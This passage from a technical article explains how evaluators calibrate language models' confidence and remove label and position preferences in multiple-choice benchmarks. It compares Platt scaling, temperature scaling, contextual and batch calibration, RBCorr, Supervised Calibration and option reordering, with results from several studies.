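| Slope 1 for all, intercept −0.6 for A only | 0.268 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.100 | B |

Most studies correct only the confidence in the answer the model has already chosen. A slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6 would lower A's 0.40 to 0.268. That is less than B's raw 0.35, but the choice would still be A because the evaluator doesn't compare the two numbers. The corrected value means only that about 27% of such answers are right.

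An evaluator can instead correct every option with the same slope and intercept. The options stay in the same order as long as the slope is positive, as in the table's third row. The four results add up to 0.998 rather than 1 because the formula treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. Dividing each result by the total makes them add up to 1 without changing the order.

Using separate parameters for each letter can change the order of the options. A leads B by 0.21 in log-odds, so an intercept of −0.2 for A alone leaves A just ahead, at 0.353 to 0.350, while an intercept of −0.6 puts B ahead. The gap in log-probabilities is only 0.13, so offsets on the two scales are not interchangeable. To fit A's parameters, the evaluator marks whether A was the right option for each calibration question. If the model's average probability for A is higher than the share of questions whose answer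 is A, the fit lowers A's probability. This is in effect option debiasing, and a related method learns per-label slopes from the examples in the prompt.

Separate parameters for each option can also fit the position of the correct answers in a benchmark. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Parameters fitted on that file would favour A on every question and reach almost perfect accuracy. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, after which always choosing the first option scored 24.8%.

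### Stated confidence in eleven small models

After the shuffling, Shen tested how well the corrections work on models' written confidence. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge. They gave each answer as a letter and their confidence as a whole number, which Shen divided by 100. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions per test and evaluated it on the remaining 1,271 from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA. Four of the 22 combinations of model and test show the range of results. The AUROC column is for the uncorrected confidence.

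| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, raw | Platt | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA | 59.0% | 0.537 | 0.389 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

Gemma3-1B was right about as often as chance but stated very high confidence. Shen applied temperature to the single stated number, so even an extreme temperature could only lower a high confidence to about 0.5. With an accuracy of 25.5%, that leaves a calibration error of at least 0.245. Platt scaling has no such limit because its intercept can lower the average confidence to the accuracy. In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was 100, the upper end of the search range, and five of those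 ended within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum error. This minimum applies only when temperature is used on a single number. Temperature applied to four option scores could lower the top probability almost to 0.25.

Shen's results are more mixed than the paper's claim that Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations and tied in one. Platt scaling's large advantage comes from models that are wrong more than half the time. For the more accurate models, the two methods often performed similarly. Qwen2.5-14B was already well calibrated on ARC, and all three corrections made its ECE there slightly worse.

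None of this made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, and Platt scaling left it unchanged because every fitted slope was positive. Gemma3-1B's ECE of 0.030 therefore shows little more than that its corrected confidence is low on average, as it should be. Even an accurate model's confidence may not identify its mistakes. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509.

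The fitted parameters also didn't carry over from one setting to another. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations where temperature scaling was workable, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one per test, and 0.072 with one for each model on each test. An evaluator who uses a temperature fitted on another benchmark may gain little.

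### More parameters, or none fitted at all

More flexible corrections can fit the calibration questions better but do worse on new ones. Lamb and colleagues compared three corrections on open-ended questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The corrections were ordinary temperature scaling, an extra network layer that predicts a different temperature for each position in the text, and vector scaling over the whole vocabulary. For each question, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured the model's uncertainty by how the answers spread over the groups.

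The single temperature usually did best. With Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a reading test, its AUROC was 0.780 when confidence was based on the number of answers in each group. Vector scaling reached 0.665, the position-dependent temperatures 0.579, and the uncorrected model 0.569. On TriviaQA the gaps were much smaller, with 0.853 for the single temperature and 0.839 to 0.843 for the others. Lamb and colleagues attribute the advantage to filler words, because a flexible correction can lower its training loss by fitting frequent words that don't affect whether an answer is right.

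AUROC could improve here because temperature acted before the model wrote its answers. Changing the temperature changed which answers appeared among the ten and which group was largest, so it could also change the final answer. Rescaling four saved letter scores has no such effect. Still, the result suggests caution about fitting many parameters with only a few hundred labelled questions.

Some corrections use preset parameters instead of fitting them to data. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues had GPT-5.1 search the web and estimate the probability of future events. For comparison, they applied what they call Platt scaling, with a fixed slope of √3 and no intercept. This pushes forecasts away from 0.5, so that 0.70 becomes 0.81 and 0.40 becomes 0.33. They chose this correction because of earlier evidence that language models' forecasts are too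 close to 0.5.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. On 1,587 questions, the fixed correction worsened the score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 (1.7%). Averaging ten independent forecasts of each event improved the score by 6.6%, so part of the error was probably random variation between runs. A slope above 1 enlarges that variation.

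The difference is small, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether it was statistically significant. It shows that a slope chosen for one generation of models can be wrong for another. It isn't evidence against Platt scaling as Platt defined it, because fitting the slope to past forecasts could have given a value below 1.

### Comparing calibration between models of different accuracy

Papers often report that one model is better calibrated than another because its ECE is lower, but a difference in accuracy alone can produce that gap. Suppose two models state a confidence of 0.9 on every question, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3. Their Brier scores, 0.17 and 0.33, also favour the more accurate model.

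Shen's models come close to this case. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, and ECE fell with size mainly because accuracy rose towards that level. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern more widely in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Across 40 pairwise model comparisons, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

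They propose three ways of comparing models at equal accuracy:

- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In their experiments this retained a median of 78% of the questions.
- Reweight the answers of the more accurate model until its weighted accuracy equals the other's. To bring 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times and each wrong one 0.4/0.2 = 2 times. The model in the example then has an ECE of 0.3, the same as its rival.
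- Have both models rate the same set of candidate answers, so that neither is judged only on its own.

Yang and colleagues applied these to small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, and to models with and without extended reasoning, on five data sets. Depending on the setting, the better-calibrated model changed in up to 53% of the comparisons by size and up to 65% of those by reasoning mode. Of the 120 cases ranked by ECE, only 28.3% had the same better-calibrated model under all three controls. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU, the figure was half.

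Controlling for accuracy can, however, penalise a model for justified confidence. A model that states 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its results to an accuracy of 60% gives it an ECE of 0.2. A user who wants to know whether a model's answers are right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence needs the ordinary ECE. The controlled versions are better suited to testing claims that larger models, or models that reason at length, recognise their own mistakes more reliably, because ordinary ECE gives the stronger model credit for answering more questions correctly.

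### What calibration changes when the choice stays the same

Calibration matters most when someone acts on a model's confidence. A system may answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and pass the other questions to a person. In one of Shen's examples, Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence was 1.00 for one answer and 0.90 for another. Platt scaling lowered these to 0.94 and 0.696. With a threshold of 0.702, the system gave the first answer, which was right, and withheld the second, which was wrong.

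The system could have made the same split with a threshold of 0.95 on the original numbers. A rising Platt curve adds no new ways to split the questions, but it lets the user set the threshold as a probability of being right. That probability is reliable only for the kind of question used in the fit. When Shen chose thresholds on ARC to keep wrong answers to at most 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the limit. Using a separate temperature for each test reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 percentage points to 0.9, but the model then answered only 34.8% of the questions instead of 99.4%. Llama3.1-8B's excess stayed near 30 points because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

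Shen also asked when a user could be confident of staying within such a limit. The procedure counts the errors above each possible threshold on the 200 calibration questions, then computes a 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate, adjusted for trying many thresholds. Only three of the 22 combinations passed at a limit of 20%: Qwen2.5-7B on ARC and Qwen2.5-14B on both tests. None passed at 10%. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which was wrong on about 8% of the ARC test questions, failed because 200 questions are too few to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

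Calibration has a more direct effect when a system compares the confidence of two models. Suppose a small model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and a large model is right 85% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. If the system picks the answer with the higher confidence, calibration changes its choice from the small model's answer to the large model's.

Hao and colleagues use this to decide which questions to send to the large model. They calibrate both models, group the calibration questions by the small model's confidence, and calculate how far the large model's average confidence exceeds the small model's in each group. The small model answers new questions that fall into the groups where this excess is smallest. Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't move any question into another group, but it can change which groups go to the large model.

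Using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, Hao and colleagues found that calibrated confidence gave better routing than raw confidence on all five language data sets. They measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that routing recovers, averaged over all levels of cost, where random routing scores 0.5. The choice of calibration method hardly mattered. On MMLU, Platt scaling, temperature scaling and histogram binning all scored 0.701. Calibration was still far from perfect, lowering the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on held-out MMLU questions from 0.183 to 0.090, so routing apparently needs only a rough estimate of where the large model is better.

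Finally, calibration changes any benchmark score that uses the probabilities, such as the Brier score or the average log-probability of the right answer. In the running example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of B, the right answer, from 0.35 to 0.39, which improves its log-probability. The model still chooses A, and with more confidence, but B also gains probability from C and D because it is a close second.

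Fitting a temperature by maximising the average log-probability of the right answers can't lower that average on the calibration questions, because the candidates include T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The fitted temperature can still lower the average on other questions. Two models' scores on such a measure are comparable only if the evaluator calibrated neither model, or calibrated both in the same way on questions that don't count towards the result.

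## Subtracting a model's preference for certain labels

Confidence calibration doesn't change the choice of A in the running example. If part of A's 0.40 comes from a general preference for the letter, an evaluator can remove that preference by dividing each option's probability by its label prior, the probability the model tends to give that label whatever the question.

### The rule for changed label frequencies

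The division comes from Bayes' rule, and statisticians used it long before language models. A program that learned to diagnose an illness from hospital records, where half the patients have it, will report the illness too often in a town where 5% do. To adapt the program, one divides each diagnosis's probability by its frequency in the hospital, multiplies by its frequency in the town, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a language model the rule is

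$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\,\pi^*(k)/\pi(k)}$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for label *y* on question *x*, $\pi(y)$ is the label prior, and $\pi^*(y)$ is the share of questions whose right answer is *y*.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, derive a fuller version by applying Bayes' rule to both the true probabilities $P^*$ and the model's probabilities $P$:

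$$P^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{P^*(x \mid y)}{P(x \mid y)}\cdot\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}$$

The last factor corrects the label frequencies. The middle factor compares the true probability of the question's text, given the label, with the probability according to the model. The simple rule drops the middle factor, which is harmless only if that factor is the same for every label. The rule therefore requires a model that weighs the evidence in each question correctly and errs only in the label frequencies.

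Here is the rule applied to the running example with two different priors, assuming that all four letters are right equally often:

| | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A |
| First prior | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | |
| Probability divided by first prior | 1.18 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.50 | B |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.308 | 0.382 | 0.179 | 0.131 | B |
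| Second prior | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Corrected and rescaled | 0.087 | 0.533 | 0.228 | 0.152 | B |

With the first prior, the choice moves from A to B because the correction lowers A by 0.35 relative to B on the logarithmic scale, which is more than A's original lead of 0.13. The correction helps here because B is the right answer. If A were right, the same correction would make the choice wrong, since the prior contains no information about the Earth's core.

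The second prior greatly exaggerates the preference for A. Using it moves A from first place to last. B still wins, but only by luck, because under that prior A beats B only if the model gives A more than seven times B's probability. If the model gave A 0.85 and B 0.13, the answer would still be B.

The correction should also account for how often each letter is the right answer. If A is right for 40% of the questions and the other letters for 20% each, dividing by the first prior and then multiplying by these shares gives A 0.471 and B 0.292. A remains the choice because part of the model's preference for it was justified. Most published methods omit this step, which implicitly assumes that every letter is right equally often.

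### Where label preferences come from

*Calibrate Before Use* shows that GPT-3 is biased towards labels that are frequent among the solved examples in the prompt, labels that come late in the prompt, and words that are common in the training text. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were. On a balanced test with 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Rearranging the same four examples could raise its accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%.

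The direction of a preference can differ between models. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found that Qwen2.5 models tended to avoid predicting the labels they had just seen, the opposite of GPT-3's tendency. An evaluator therefore has to measure each model's preference instead of assuming it.

The subject of the texts can also bias a model towards a label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J random words from a collection of tweets and asked whether they were hate speech. GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, although the two labels were nearly equally common in the collection. Random English words produced no such preference.

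### Estimating the prior from inputs without content

Contextual calibration, the method in *Calibrate Before Use*, keeps the prompt and its solved examples but replaces the question with a string such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability on a real question by its probability on that string. With one negative and one positive review as examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 for "N/A", so after the division "Positive" wins only if its probability on a real review is above 0.618. For another film-review prompt, the best possible threshold was 0.68, which gave an accuracy of 94%.

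The method averages the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and the marker that stands for a hidden word in some older models. It needs three extra runs for each prompt and no labelled data beyond the solved examples. It raised the accuracy of the largest version of GPT-3 at sorting news into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no solved examples. The gain depends on the string used. In one film-review test, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" and to 79.4% with "the man."

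The method assumes that an input without content should give every label the same probability. This is reasonable if every label is right equally often and the input really has no content, but either condition can fail. On QNLI, a test that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the evaluator has to replace both the question and the sentence with "N/A". *Batch Calibration* suggests that these matching texts bias the model towards "yes". The correction then penalises "yes", and the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

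Fei and colleagues replace "N/A" with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts, a method called domain-context calibration. They build 20 random-word texts, each as long as the task's average text, and average the model's probabilities over them. The random words keep the subject but lose most of the meaning, so the estimate includes preferences like the one for "hate".

Fei and colleagues measured macro-F1 on three sets of tweets. This score combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and gives all labels equal weight. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration, which uses random words from the task. Without examples, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. Random words don't solve the problem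 with sentence pairs, however, and they lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QNLI to 65.6%.

Contextual and domain-context calibration can also count as contrasts between two inputs, since they compare the scores for a real question with those for an empty one.

### Estimating the prior from real questions

Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs by averaging the model's probabilities over *M* real test questions:

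$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i)$$

The evaluator already has these probabilities, so the correction needs no extra runs and no labels. *Batch Calibration* reports good results with only about ten questions. Over 13 tasks with one solved example per label, the method raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4% and domain-context calibration to 65.0%. Batch calibration could still lower accuracy on individual tasks. The larger PaLM 2-L's accuracy at recognising duplicate questions fell from 82.6% to 79.6%.

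Averaging the model's probabilities over test questions mixes its preference for certain labels with the labels' true frequencies. Suppose "yes" is right 80% of the time, and a model with no preference gives every right answer a probability of 0.95, whether it is "yes" or "no". Its average probability for "yes" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.77, so after batch calibration "yes" wins only when its original probability is above 0.77. Multiplying by the true frequencies brings this threshold back to about 0.46. An evaluator who doesn't know the true frequencies can't tell from the average alone whether the model favours "yes" or "yes" is right more often.

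An evaluator with some labelled questions can also adjust the strength of the correction by multiplying the log-prior by a number γ before subtracting it. In the running example with the first prior, B overtakes A once γ exceeds about 0.38. *Batch Calibration* tries values between −5 and 5 and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on 128 examples per label. This raised PaLM 2-S's average from 74.3% to 75.3%. Because the search selects for accuracy, it may not produce balanced answers, and it could choose a negative γ, which would strengthen the model's preference.

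Bhatt and Ivanova's (2026) method, RBCorr, draws a sample of questions in which each option is the right answer equally often. It averages each option's log-probability over the sample and subtracts the averages from the scores on all other questions. It uses the right answers only to balance the sample, so an uneven answer key doesn't distort its estimate of the model's preference. A sample of about 100 questions was enough for stable results.

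Averaging log-probabilities can lead to a different answer than averaging probabilities. If a model gives "yes" 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 on three questions, the ordinary average is 0.40, but the average logarithm corresponds to 0.15. For "no", they are 0.60 and 0.54. On a new question where "yes" has 0.35, dividing by the ordinary averages keeps "no" as the choice, while subtracting the average logarithms changes it to "yes". One very confident answer can therefore strongly affect RBCorr when the sample is small.

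The four methods make the following assumptions about the answer key:

| Method | Source of the prior | Assumption about the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Placeholders such as "N/A" | Every label is right equally often |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | Every label is right equally often |
| Batch calibration | The test questions | Every label is right equally often, or the estimate itself is off |
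| RBCorr | Answered questions, balanced by label | The estimate allows for an uneven key, but the final choice still treats all labels as equally frequent |

Evaluators can also estimate a prior by reordering the options, and they need a separate correction if the labels differ in length.

### Large gains on yes-no questions, almost none on MMLU

Bhatt and Ivanova compared three of the methods on balanced sets of questions, with two solved examples in each prompt. The table shows the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with changes in percentage points.

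| Test | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes-no | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI, yes-no reading questions | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI, inference between sentences | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MNLI, inference between sentences | 49.2% | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
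| MMLU, science and mathematics | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 68.3% | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The model preferred certain labels much more strongly on some tests than on others. Bhatt and Ivanova measured this bias as the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the model to choose every label equally often. The share was 41% on bAbI and 4% to 15% on the four parts of MMLU. The instruction-tuned version of the same model had less bias on most tests and usually gained less from RBCorr, which added 2.1 points to its initial score of 86.6% on bAbI.

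On MMLU, contextual calibration created a preference for certain labels in the base model, raising its bias by 26 to 41 percentage points. One likely reason is that replacing the question with "N/A" leaves the letters without answers beside them. The probabilities of A, B, C and D may then have little to do with the model's preferences when it has four answers to choose from. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points.

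RBCorr reduced the bias on MMLU's science and mathematics questions from 14.6% to 3.8%, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. At least a tenth of the answers must have changed, and the new answers were right about as often as the old ones. Bhatt and Ivanova argue that such a result is still useful because it rules out label bias as the explanation for a low score.

### A correction fitted to one prompt rarely suits another

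If a preference for "no" or for the letter A were a stable trait of a model, an evaluator could measure it once and reuse the correction. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this with 12 open models by taking offsets from one condition and applying them to another that differed only in the data set, the model or the prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction achieved by the target condition's own correction.

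| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model, within one family | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

The 80% requirement is strict, especially where the target's own correction gained little. But corrections borrowed from another model or prompt format also gave no benefit on average, so published offsets are of little use to other evaluators, who have to estimate their own.

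Estimating the label prior takes a lot of computation when the prompt changes with every question, for example because the software picks solved examples that resemble the question. Each prompt then has its own label prior. Contextual calibration needs three extra runs per question, and a separate batch estimate for each prompt needs one run for every input in the batch.

Tan and colleagues avoid most of this extra work by predicting the prior from the surprisal of each solved example's label, which is the label's negative log-probability just before the model reads it. In tests with two labels, positive examples with higher surprisal raised the prior for "positive" by more. A small neural network, trained on labelled questions, turns the sequence of surprisals into one offset per label. Across eight data sets, this correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and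 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B compared with no correction.

### Balanced answers can still ignore the question

A method can raise accuracy while leaving much of the bias in place, or remove the bias without raising accuracy. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, therefore measured the two separately on 279 tasks with ten models. They grouped the questions by right answer, averaged each label's probability within each group, and then averaged across the groups, so that an uneven answer key would not look like bias. They also compared accuracy between labels, because average probabilities can hide a strong preference. For example, a model that gives "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on every question always answers "yes", but its bias by the first measure is small.

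In Reif and Schwartz's tests, contextual calibration brought little or no gain and made the bias of instruction-tuned models considerably worse. Domain-context calibration helped mainly when the prompt had few or no solved examples. With eight or more, it mostly failed to improve instruction-tuned models. Their own correction, which estimates the label prior from the model's predictions on the solved examples in the prompt, was the most accurate of the label-prior corrections for Llama-2 models. Considerable bias remained after correction.

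A model's preference for one label can be so strong that it gives the same answer to every question. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words, replacing "positive" and "negative" with pairs such as "fast" and "slow". With "circle" and "square" as the labels, all five models answered "circle" almost every time. A model that does this scores 50% on a balanced test, the same as random guessing, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

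When Guo and Yuan compared the scores of the two labels with eight solved examples in the prompt, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair had collapsed in this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores did not depend on the question once the preference was removed, so the balanced answers were no better than guesses. The 36 repaired cases show that a fixed preference can hide real information about the questions, but an evaluator can distinguish them from the other nine only by checking accuracy as well as balance.

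### Why an offset can't reverse a model's judgement

With two labels, a model answers "yes" when the log-odds of "yes" are above zero and "no" when they are below. Dividing each label's probability by its prior moves this threshold but keeps the questions in the same order. It therefore can't fix a model that mostly gives higher log-odds to questions whose answer is "no" than to those whose answer is "yes". Gundem and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right 30% of the time. Moving the threshold raises its accuracy to 50% at best, while also swapping the answers on either side of the threshold raises it to 80%.

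Their method, Supervised Calibration, learns a slope as well as an offset. It takes one label as the reference and computes each other label's log-odds against it, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, written $m_c$. The corrected log-odds are

$$L_c = w_c\,m_c + b_c$$

where $w_c$ is the slope and $b_c$ the offset. Label-prior methods are the special case where every slope is 1. Log-odds also avoid a problem with separate slopes described earlier, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

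In the running example, B's log-odds against A are ln(0.35/0.40), or −0.13. A slope of −0.5 with no offset changes this to 0.07, which puts B ahead of A. Adding an offset of 0.2 instead gives the same result. But if the model gives B 0.60 and A 0.20 on another question, the log-odds are 1.10, and the two corrections disagree. The offset leaves B ahead, while the negative slope gives −0.55 and puts A ahead. With this slope, a stronger preference for B gives A a larger lead.

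Gundem and colleagues fit the slopes and offsets using only the solved examples already in the prompt. With four examples, for instance, they put two in the prompt and treat the other two as questions with known answers, then repeat this with other selections and orders. One restriction keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones if the model already does well on the held-out examples. Another penalises corrections that give different answers when the examples change. Prediction is slow because it averages over many selections of examples. With eight examples in the full prompt, fitting took 490 seconds, and answering 256 test questions then took between 43 and 260 seconds, compared with about 11 for the other methods.

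The most striking result came from SST-5, which asks for one of five grades for a sentence from a film review. These are the accuracies with eight examples:

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 24.3% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.1% | 50.1% | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 54.2% | 34.9% | 48.5% |

For Qwen2-7B, the improvement came from the slopes. When Gundem and colleagues fixed every slope at 1 and learned only the offsets, accuracy was 22.3%, slightly lower than without any correction. The learned slope for "negative" against "very negative" was −0.19, so the method reversed the model's judgement between those two grades.

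This explanation isn't needed for the other two models, because contextual calibration gave them higher accuracy using offsets alone. For both models, though, Supervised Calibration had the better macro-F1, which counts all five grades equally (45.4 against 28.2 for Mistral-7B, for example). With eight examples, it had the highest average accuracy over all nine data sets for each model, but not the highest accuracy on every data set.

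### Correction or new classifier?

Gundem and colleagues state that fitting their method is equivalent to logistic regression with the model's log-odds as inputs. Logistic regression is a standard way to train a classifier, so the 43.5% may no longer describe Qwen2-7B.

There is a reasonable case that it does. The fit uses no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt, and for five labels it learns only eight numbers for each prompt size. A function this simple can't grade film reviews by itself. If the model's scores contained no information about the grades, multiplying them by a slope would not bring accuracy to 43.5%.

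On the other hand, the uncorrected model also had the eight examples and still chose the wrong grades. If a student always confuses two technical terms, a teacher who swaps the terms before marking will find that the student can tell the two things apart, but the student still doesn't know which term means what. A negative slope likewise shows that the scores distinguish the grades, but the meaning of the labels comes from the answer key.

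How a correction uses the right answers therefore matters in an evaluation. RBCorr uses them only to balance a sample, while the adjustable version of batch calibration chooses one number by the accuracy it gives, and Supervised Calibration fits a slope and an offset for every label but one. The more a method is fitted to the right answers, the more its result measures the model and the fitted classifier together. It would be fair to compare such a result with that of another small classifier trained on the same examples.

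Reversing slopes are also doubtful for letter scoring. A model can misuse "terrible" consistently because the word has the same meaning for every film review, but the letter B stands for a different answer on every question. A negative slope would mean that the higher the model scores B, the less likely B is to be right, whatever answer it stands for. This could help if a model systematically mixed up its letters, but Gundem and colleagues tested only label words with a fixed meaning.

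## Reordering the options to remove letter and position preferences

An evaluator can also measure and remove a label preference by asking the same question with the options in a different order. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used reordering to show how large the effect can be. They rearranged the options in MMLU so that the right answer to every question had the letter A, then did the same for B, C and D. These are the accuracies of four models:

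| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Moving the right answers changed llama-30B's score by 27 points on the same questions. With every right answer at A, it outscored gpt-3.5-turbo, which was 14 points ahead in the original order. A model that always answered A would score 100% in the A column and 0% in the next three, so a high score in one column is weak evidence of knowledge. The differences between the columns are more informative, because they would be close to zero for a model that ignored the order.

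The models, which date from 2023 or earlier, favoured different letters. Falcon-inst-40B scored highest when the right answers were at D, and gpt-3.5-turbo when they were at C. Even models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, had different preferences.

### Letters or positions?

In an ordinary prompt, A is always the first option, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by giving the options letters in a random order, such as B, D, A, C. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracy scores, one each for the questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters, and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that most of the bias comes from the letters. Position still mattered for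 some models, including llama-30B, which kept a clear preference when the options had no letters.

By contrast, *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the order of the options usually affected the answers of PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 more than the letters did. One test reversed the letters but left the answer texts in place. Another reversed the list but let each text keep its letter. GPT-3.5 changed 24.2% of its MMLU answers in the first test and 31.0% in the second. Across the three models and six benchmarks, reversing the list changed more answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

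The two studies measured different things, so both results can be true. Answers can change often without favouring any one position, and such changes largely cancel out in a comparison of average accuracies. Most corrections don't need to settle the question, because moving an answer text from A to B in an ordinary list changes both its letter and its position, so the same correction covers both preferences.

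### Averaging over the cyclic orderings

The most direct correction is to ask the question in several orders and average the probabilities of each answer text. With four options there are 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put every text once at every letter. These are the cyclic orderings, in which each option moves down one place and the last one moves to the top. Here they are for the running example, with invented numbers for the three new orders:

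| Texts at A, B, C, D | basalt | iron | magma | quartz | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt, iron, magma, quartz | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | basalt |
| quartz, basalt, iron, magma | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.19 | iron |
| magma, quartz, basalt, iron | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.13 | iron |
| iron, magma, quartz, basalt | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.11 | iron |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 | iron |

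Each text has its highest probability when it is option A, which suggests that the model prefers that letter. Each text is option A exactly once, so averaging mostly cancels out the preference, and the model's choice becomes iron, the right answer.

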